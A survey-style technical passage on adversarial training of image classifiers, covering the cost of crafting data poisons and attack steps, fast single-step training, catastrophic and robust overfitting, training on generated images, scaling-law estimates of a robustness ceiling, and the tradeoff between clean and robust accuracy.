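The choice of crafting model matters more than augmentation or rounding. Fowl and colleagues made poisons on five network designs and trained five designs on each set. Poisons from ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, did the most damage to all five, leaving clean accuracies of 6% to 11%. Making the poisons on the victim's own design did not help. VGG19, an older design, scored 11% when trained on poisons from ResNet-18 and 21% when trained on poisons from another VGG19.

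An adversarially trained crafting model is a poor choice for this purpose. With a robust ResNet-18 as the crafting model, the victim models kept clean accuracies of 78% to 86%.

### Counting gradients

One epoch of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 computes a weight gradient for each of 50,000 images. An attack step computes a pixel gradient, which takes similar work, so both can be counted in the same unit.

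Making a fixed set of 50,000 perturbed images with 100 steps per image takes 5 million pixel gradients, as much work as 100 epochs of ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues used 100 steps, and Fowl and colleagues used 250, which takes 12.5 million gradients. Each restart of the attack adds the same number of gradients.

With refreshed perturbations and 7 steps, every epoch needs 350,000 pixel gradients as well as the usual 50,000 weight gradients, for a total of 400,000, or eight times as many as ordinary training. During the 15th epoch, the running total of pixel gradients exceeds the number needed to perturb a fixed set with 100 steps. During the 36th, it exceeds the number needed for a fixed set with 250 steps.

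The totals below assume 100 epochs of training for the final model and 40 for the crafting model, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fowl and colleagues, with one attack per image:

| Procedure | Pixel gradients | Weight gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 5 million | 5 million |
| Fixed set, 100 steps | 5 million | 7 million | 12 million |
| Fixed set, 250 steps | 12.5 million | 7 million | 19.5 million |
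| Refreshed, 7 steps | 35 million | 5 million | 40 million |
| Refreshed, 1 step | 5 million | 5 million | 10 million |

A second model trained on the same fixed set adds only 5 million, while a second adversarially trained model adds another 40 million.

Fowl and colleagues found that taking more steps to perturb a fixed training set lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on it, from 16.5% with 50 steps to 9.9% with 100 and 6.3% with 250. Training the crafting model and perturbing CIFAR-10 took about six hours on four graphics processors (GPUs). They estimated that using a ready-made crafting model and a single restart would make this about eight times faster, which comes to around 45 minutes.

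*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that, with refreshed perturbations, training with $K$ attack steps takes about $K + 1$ times the computation of ordinary training. It puts the slowdown in practice at 3 to 30 times, which by that rule corresponds to attacks of 2 to 29 steps. In the paper's own CIFAR-10 timings, ordinary training took 780 minutes and 7-step adversarial training took 5,418, which is 6.9 times as long and slightly below the 8 times expected from the rule. Attack steps may take a little less time than weight updates because the program can skip the weight gradients.

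A slowdown of this size is inconvenient on CIFAR-10 but a serious obstacle on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues mention two earlier teams that did adversarial training on ImageNet, one using 53 GPUs and the other 128.

### Cheaper ways to refresh

"Free" adversarial training, introduced by Shafahi and colleagues, computes the weight gradient and the pixel gradient in a single backward pass through the network. Ordinary training uses only the weight gradient. Free training updates the weights with it, then uses the pixel gradient to move the perturbation by a full step of $\varepsilon$ and clips the perturbation to the budget.

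Each pass gives only one attack step, so the program repeats the same minibatch $m$ times before moving on. To keep the total work constant, it divides the number of epochs by $m$. With $m = 8$, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25. The final perturbation from one minibatch is the starting point for the next, even though the images are different.

When each minibatch was repeated $m = 8$ times, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training, and robust accuracy was comparable to that of 7-step training. More repeats lowered clean accuracy, from 91.5% with $m = 2$ to 83.9% with $m = 10$.

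Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM, a single-step attack that most researchers had abandoned for training. They suspected that free training worked because its perturbations did not start from zero. Their version starts from a random point within the budget, takes one signed step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and clips the result. It needs two backward passes per image, so each epoch takes as much compute as two ordinary ones.

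They reported training a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for free training and 80 hours for PGD training in earlier work. Most of that gain came from elsewhere. They also used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that allows fewer epochs, both borrowed from a competition in fast ordinary training. The same techniques helped the slower methods too:

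| Method, with the fast-training techniques | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start, α = 10/255 | 12 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Free training, m = 8 | 21 | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Under the same conditions, single-step training is nearly six times as fast as 7-step training but about 4.6 percentage points less robust. Wong and colleagues called the two equally effective. Their single-step result does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for 7-step training, but it falls short of what Wong and colleagues got when they reran 7-step training themselves.

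Another way to save work is to carry each image's perturbation over to the next epoch. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, spread a multi-step attack over consecutive epochs, so that each epoch runs only one step. On CIFAR-10 this cut training time by up to 76% compared with multi-step methods, and accuracy fell by less than 3.8%. The program has to store a perturbation for every image, and if the images are randomly cropped, last epoch's perturbation may no longer line up with this epoch's pixels.

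Skipping the attack for part of the training also reduces computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, trained on ordinary images first and switched to adversarial training later, which reduced computation by 8% to 25%. By the $K + 1$ rule, a 25% reduction with a 7-step attack would mean skipping the attack for about 29% of the epochs.

### Catastrophic overfitting

During single-step training, a network can become more robust for a while and then, within about one epoch, lose all robustness to multi-step attacks, while its accuracy against the single-step attack rises sharply. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues had already found that networks trained on FGSM with large perturbation budgets had no robustness to PGD. They attributed this to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to handle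 without becoming robust to others.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing only with FGSM would therefore have shown a large improvement. Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse either, since a collapsed network in the experiments of Wong and colleagues still classified 85% of ordinary images correctly.

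The explanation that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose concerns how straight the loss is around each image. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the pixel gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. They measured this with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a random change within the budget, and the measure averages over many images and changes. It equals 1 if the loss is linear and is close to 0 if the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. When the network collapsed, its gradient alignment dropped sharply.

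In the two-pixel example, the single large step lowered the loss, and the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of that step is −0.81. Single-step training can reduce its loss by curving the loss surface this way around every image. The attack then reaches a point where the loss is low, so the training loss is low too, but harmful perturbations remain elsewhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer, where a single filter was enough to make the loss strongly curved.

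Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' suggestion that the random start helps by giving the network more varied perturbations. To test it, they ran 10-step PGD training but pushed every pixel change to exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, which removes that variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training.

Their own answer is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Some values start near one edge, move towards the other and stop short of it. The root-mean-square change per value is

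$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 10$ levels, the formula gives about 7.1, whereas plain FGSM changes every value by 8. A smaller change stays closer to the region where the gradient is accurate. With $\alpha = 16$, every value reaches the edge wherever it started, so the formula gives 8 again and the benefit should disappear. Wong and colleagues had found 0% robust accuracy at that step size.

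FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, about the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Both figures come from runs that stopped before any collapse. The random start worked up to a budget of 9/255, but robust accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. Free training also failed at larger budgets.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at larger perturbation budgets but made single-step training about three times slower. By the rough count above, that is six times the computation of ordinary training, which loses most of the saving over a 7-step attack.

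Later work has looked for remedies that need less computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, as in the two-pixel example. A few of these "abnormal" examples appear before the collapse, so they give early warning of it. Penalising them during training prevented the collapse with negligible extra computation.

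*SORA* (2026) describes several other approaches, including a 2025 method that sets each image's step size according to how closely the starting noise matches the gradient's direction. Another 2025 method, which *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) cites, removes label information. One approach in *SORA*'s survey uses larger random noise and drops the clipping step. Both changes tend to make perturbations longer, which fits poorly with the idea that shorter perturbations are what matters.

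The cause of catastrophic overfitting is still debated. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response in a network. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to gradual movement of the weights. Anyone using single-step training should run a multi-step attack on a few images every epoch, which takes little compute and reveals the collapse immediately.

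### Borrowing perturbations from other models

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) tests a method between a fixed set and full refreshing. The model trains on perturbed images with their true labels, as in adversarial training, but some of the perturbations come from other trained, frozen networks. The model can't weaken these perturbations by changing its own loss surface, because they are computed from the other networks' gradients.

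According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the method needs less computation per minibatch than standard adversarial training, but it takes longer to converge and gives slightly lower accuracy. The review attributes the saving to the frozen weights, but freezing alone saves little, because computing a pixel gradient takes as much work on a frozen network as on one of the same size that is being trained. The larger advantage is that the perturbations can be computed before training starts, as with a fixed set.

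Tramèr and colleagues mainly wanted their defence to resist black-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues objected that it is not effective when the attacker has the weights, because PGD reliably finds harmful perturbations for networks trained with it. According to the review, a random step followed by FGSM also gets past the defence.

The objection is convincing, because perturbations computed on another network can be a very weak test. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary images and 86.0% of images with 7-step perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the same attack used the network's own gradients.

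## Does training on refreshed perturbations make a model resist attack?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers much harder to attack, but far from immune. On CIFAR-10, a multi-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 makes an ordinarily trained network misclassify almost every image. The first convincing adversarially trained network, in 2017, classified a little under half of the attacked images correctly. By 2024 the best network classified nearly three quarters correctly, and most of the gain came from extra training images and more computation.

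### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their true labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Min-max problems like this go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them in the 1930s and 1940s.

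The objective is attractive because the inner maximum covers every permitted perturbation, including those no attacker has tried. If the worst-case cross-entropy on an image is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class more than half of the probability under any perturbation within the budget. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it.

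### Why the training program may ignore the attack

For each minibatch, the training program computes the perturbations, then updates the weights as if the perturbed images were ordinary data. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so an update that lowers the loss on the old perturbation might raise the loss on another.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, deals with this. Let $g(\theta, \delta)$ be the loss on one image and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta} g(\theta, \delta)$ its worst case. Suppose that the weight gradient of $g$ is continuous, that the set of permitted perturbations is closed and bounded, and that exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum. Then

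$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The right-hand side treats $\delta^*$ as a constant, which is what the training program does.

After a small weight update, the old worst perturbation still gives nearly the highest loss, because the loss is almost flat in the perturbation near its maximum. For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and one pixel, and its loss is $g = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation to the pixel and lies between −1 and 1. At $\theta = 0.5$, the worst perturbation is $\delta = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.125. If $\theta$ rises to 0.51, the loss at the old perturbation becomes 0.13. The worst perturbation is now $\delta = 0.51$, where the loss is 0.13005.

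Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions because their loss has kinks, which come from common components such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) that change slope abruptly. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training will almost never land exactly on a kink.

PGD also finds local maxima of the loss, not the global one. The proof therefore uses a smaller set of perturbations, within which the local maximum is the highest point. The theorem then applies to an attacker who has to stay in that set. An update makes progress against the perturbation that PGD found, but the argument doesn't rule out a worse one elsewhere in the budget.

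Ties between perturbations are a less obvious problem. Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and two perturbations give losses of $a + 3b$ and $a - 3b$. At (0, 0) both losses are 0, so both perturbations are maximisers. A step against the gradient of the first loss, to (−0.1, −0.3), lowers that loss to −1.0 but raises the second to 0.8. The worst-case loss has therefore risen, although lowering $a$ alone would have reduced both losses. In their appendix, Mądry and colleagues claimed that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction of descent, but they only proved that moving *along* the gradient raises the worst-case loss. When there are ties, moving against the gradient may not lower it.

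Exact ties must be rare in practice, but near-ties may not be. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images, the runs ended at widely separated perturbations with about the same loss. So the theorem motivates adversarial training but doesn't really justify it, and the case for the method is mostly empirical. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training.

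### The first results

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each on ordinary images, on one-step (FGSM) perturbations and on 7-step PGD perturbations, with a budget of 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
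| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Croce and Hein later measured the released network's accuracy under AutoAttack at about 44%.

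Neither FGSM-trained network had any resistance to PGD, yet both classified FGSM-perturbed images more accurately than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking. FGSM uses the true label and produces patterns so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from them. The problem is less severe at small perturbation budgets, because one step often finds nearly the same perturbation as many steps do.

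On MNIST, with the much larger perturbation budget of 0.3, PGD training gave 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. The same network design, trained on ordinary digits, fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

The MNIST network learned to threshold pixels, a method that only works on simple images. It used three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight, so it only tested whether a pixel was brighter than some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a black pixel (0) that the attacker raises to 0.3 still counts as black, and a white pixel (1) lowered to 0.7 still counts as white. Photographs have no such clear gap between dark and light pixels, which probably explains much of the difference between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. Mądry and colleagues also built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training,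 and a simple PGD attack made it misclassify every test image.

### Small networks give up

Mądry and colleagues also varied the size of the MNIST network, starting with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, then doubling it repeatedly. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits accurately, but under PGD training they ended up giving the same answer for every image.

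A network that always gives equal probability to ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, and no attacker can raise it. If every accurate classifier that a small network can represent has a worst-case loss above 2.3, then a network that ignores the image does better on the min-max objective.

A robust classifier needs more capacity than an ordinary one because it has to keep the entire ℓ∞ box around each training image on the correct side of its boundary, not just the image itself. A simple curve may be enough to separate the images, but a boundary that separates the boxes has to bend around their corners. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss in these experiments, although on CIFAR-10 the extra width raised clean accuracy by 8 points and accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.

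### Robust overfitting

Longer training usually improves an ordinary image classifier's test accuracy or leaves it level, but adversarially trained classifiers get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still decreasing.

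They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. In the table below, SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
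| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

Robust overfitting sets in gradually, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that affects single-step training. Robust overfitting also occurs with strong multi-step attacks, so using a better attack during training doesn't fix it.

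The simplest remedy is to stop training early, or to save the weights regularly and keep the best version. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the improvements that newer algorithms had claimed over PGD training. One of these algorithms was TRADES, a popular refinement of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Its published robust accuracy was 56.6%, while plain PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 56.8%. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

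Some of these comparisons select the best epoch using the test images, which slightly inflates the result. A proper procedure selects it using separate held-out images.

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, masking part of each image, and blending pairs of images. None beat early stopping, and combining them with it added little. Reducing the size of the weight updates more smoothly only made the learning curves smoother and lowered their peaks. The one exception was training on additional unlabelled images. Its results varied widely from epoch to epoch, but the best epochs beat early stopping.

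### What the network memorises

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces robust overfitting to particular training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each of several network designs on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. They took each model at its peak robust accuracy and looked for training images that all 60 models of a design got wrong. Of the 50,000 training images, they found 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for a large WideResNet (a residual network with widened layers).

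A bigger network can learn many of these images, so the images themselves are not defective. Lee and Chung argue that when a network can't find a robust pattern in an image, continued training pushes it to memorise accidental details of that image instead. Memorising these details lowers the training loss but doesn't help on new images, and the details eventually outweigh the robust patterns the network had learned.

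A version of this has been proved for a two-layer network with two robust patterns, one of which the network can't represent. The proof imposes this limitation by forcing the weights to ignore that pattern, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it is the main cause in large networks.

Their experiments with distillation, in which a student network trains on a teacher network's probabilities instead of fixed labels, fit this account. A teacher saved at its robust peak reduced the student's overfitting, while the same teacher saved at the end of training made it worse. In their theory, a teacher that is uncertain about the difficult images removes the pressure on the student to memorise them. This also helps explain why more robust teachers sometimes produce less robust students. A large teacher may be confident because of patterns that its small student can't represent.

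### Generated images

If memorisation is the problem, more images should help, because a network has less opportunity to memorise an image that it sees only once or twice. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. It also cites a theorem that a function that changes slowly needs many more than $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ training examples with $d$ values each. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. The theorem makes assumptions that photographs may not satisfy, so this number is at most a hint that robust networks have to be large.

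The extra images can be synthetic. By 2021, several teams were training classifiers on CIFAR-10 images generated by a diffusion model, a network that makes images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. By then, all the leading models without outside data on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, used such images.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the older image generator with a newer one and left the training almost unchanged. The two generators' images look equally good to a person, but the newer ones have a lower FID, which means they are statistically closer to real images. A medium-sized network trained with one million of the newer images reached 63.35% robust accuracy, nearly matching the earlier record of 63.38% for that network, which used 100 million of the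 older images.

Wang and colleagues trained their best network on 50 million generated images. It reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each minibatch contained one real image for every four generated ones. Over the full run, training used each generated image fewer than two times on average and each real image about 400 times. Wang and colleagues report that robust overfitting disappeared.

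The generator was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the classifier gained no outside data. The generated images presumably help by filling in the space between the real ones, as an elaborate form of augmentation.

Wang and colleagues also kept a running average of the network's weights, a common remedy for fluctuations late in training. After each update, the new average is 99.5% of the old average plus 0.5% of the new weights. They tested the network with the averaged weights, which mostly reflect roughly the last 200 updates.

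The gains since 2020 look like this on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255 and all under AutoAttack:

| Year and training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 2020, larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021, 100 million older generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
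| 2023, 50 million newer generated images (Wang and colleagues) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

In the last three rows, which use the same network design, generated images and longer training raised robust accuracy by 13.6 points and clean accuracy by 8. Training classifiers to match both the labels and a diffusion model's internal representations may also help. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains across datasets from this method.

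### Scaling laws and a ceiling

How much further could size and data go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of networks to find out. The networks had between 6 and 316 million parameters, and the training sets had between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of images $D$. With perfect image quality, their main formula is

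$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Lower image quality raises both $B$ and $E$.

When the images were good, it was most efficient to increase network size $N$ and training set size $D$ at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be about three times as large. By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too big for its training set. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59%. With a larger computing budget, Bartoldson and colleagues then set a record of 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy, still with perturbations of up to 8/255.

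The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Training the record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, roughly a billionth as many.

To see what the ceiling might mean, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team tried to classify these images and got about 64% right on average, about 25 points lower than on the unperturbed versions. If people got the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the full perturbed test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

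Some of the perturbed images had in effect changed class. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid because neither the three people nor GPT-4, the fourth rater, could reliably see the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. A budget of 8/255 is meant to keep an image looking the same, and it generally does when the attack targets an ordinary network. A robust network responds to patterns closer to those that people use, so an attack on it has to change those patterns. In a blurry image of 32 × 32 pixels, a change of 8 levels is sometimes enough to do that. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and people 96.46%.

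The explanation of why 100% is out of reach is persuasive, but the 90% figure is less reliable. Three raters from the research team are a very small sample, and they also misread some of the clean versions. The attack targeted the network rather than the raters, so 90.46% doesn't measure how robust people are. The ceiling comes from extrapolating far beyond any trained network, and its close match with the raters' score could be partly luck.

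### ImageNet and vision-language models

Researchers usually test ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10, so the figures for the two are not comparable. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong models:

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, ε = 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
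| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

These figures come from a sample of 1,000 validation images, so each could easily be off by 3 points. Even so, they are a large improvement on 2020, when the best ImageNet network of Rice and colleagues had 37.3% accuracy at this budget under a weaker attack. Training for the four newer models used an attack with only three steps.

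Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are harder to train adversarially because they are large, and adversarial training would multiply the already large amount of compute they need. Bartoldson and colleagues note that researchers working on large language and vision-language models have doubted whether making them robust is practical. An option that takes less compute is to adversarially train only the image encoder, the comparatively small network that turns a picture into numbers for the language model.

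Better general ability is not a substitute for training on perturbed images. Fox and colleagues attacked two open vision-language models and found that Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger budgets.

### Outside the trained budget

Resistance holds for budgets up to the one used in training, then falls at larger ones. The fall is gradual on CIFAR-10. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) reports that a network trained at 8/255 had an accuracy of 53% at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255 when attacked with 200-step PGD. On MNIST the drop is abrupt, from 91% at the trained budget of 0.3 to 15% at 0.4. A network that relies on brightness thresholds would behave this way, because its protection fails once the attacker can push pixels across the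 threshold.

Training at a larger budget from the start often fails, since the loss on attacked images never comes down. Shaeiri and colleagues got around this by starting from a network already trained at a smaller budget and continuing for five epochs at the larger one:

| CIFAR-10 training budget | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
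| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Raising the budget to 16/255 is a plausible tradeoff for someone who expects strong attacks, but 32/255 ruins the classifier and yields only 16% robust accuracy, when guessing gives 10%. The same method worked much better on MNIST, with 90% accuracy at a budget of 0.4.

Large budgets also need careful testing. With a budget of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Shaeiri and colleagues still managed to train MNIST networks at these budgets. If a network appears to learn under such an attack, the attack used in training is missing perturbations that exist.

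Resistance carries over only partly to attacks measured in other norms. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 still had good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white, a change far outside the training budget. Shaeiri and colleagues found only about 30% accuracy for a similar network at an ℓ2 size of 5, and about 60% when the ℓ∞ training budget was 0.4. Both results relied on PGD, which follows the gradient. A threshold filter has zero gradient for any pixel below its threshold, so a better attack would probably find more errors.

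In practice, researchers train separate models for separate norms. The best ℓ2 model of Wang and colleagues has 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.86% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. The 84.86% is not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ figure of 70.69%, because the ℓ2 budget is tighter. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 size more than three times that budget.

Pixel budgets exclude most of the ways two pictures can differ. To test robust ImageNet models on such differences, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust models confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the others predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. The four models tested predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about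 chance.

That last result is weaker than it looks because the two models in a pair always give opposite answers. A person who agrees with one must disagree with the other, so the average has to be 50%. The result shows only that none of the four models was clearly closer to people than its rivals. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so these models got a little over half of the way from chance to human agreement.

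## What else does adversarial training change in a model?

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, and it changes which patterns the network relies on. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy on these images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of this loss may be unavoidable, no matter how much data a developer collects.

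### One dependable feature and many weak ones

The argument uses an invented task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one dependable feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and is otherwise its opposite. It also has $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and a small mean, which is $+\eta$ when the label is +1 and $-\eta$ when the label is −1.

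Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. One weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 on the correct side and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the dependable feature.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The dependable feature moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is still 95% accurate.

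Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. The dependable feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies only 1% of inputs, so it must get at least four-fifths of that 5% right by following the weak features. But the attacker can reverse the weak features in the other 95% of inputs, which makes them look just like inputs whose dependable feature is wrong. The classifier will again follow the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, this time wrongly. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the same reasoning gives a limit of 76%.

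These limits come from the task itself, so more data wouldn't raise them. The training method does affect accuracy. In a version of the task where the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training produces a linear classifier with over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces one with 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

To see whether real images behave like this, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight to pixels that barely predicted the digit, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the most predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

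The proof assumes that a model can reach very high accuracy only by using non-robust features, which predict the label but which an attacker can reverse. Nobody has shown this for photographs. People classify photographs well, and small perturbations rarely fool them, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks.

### TRADES makes the balance adjustable

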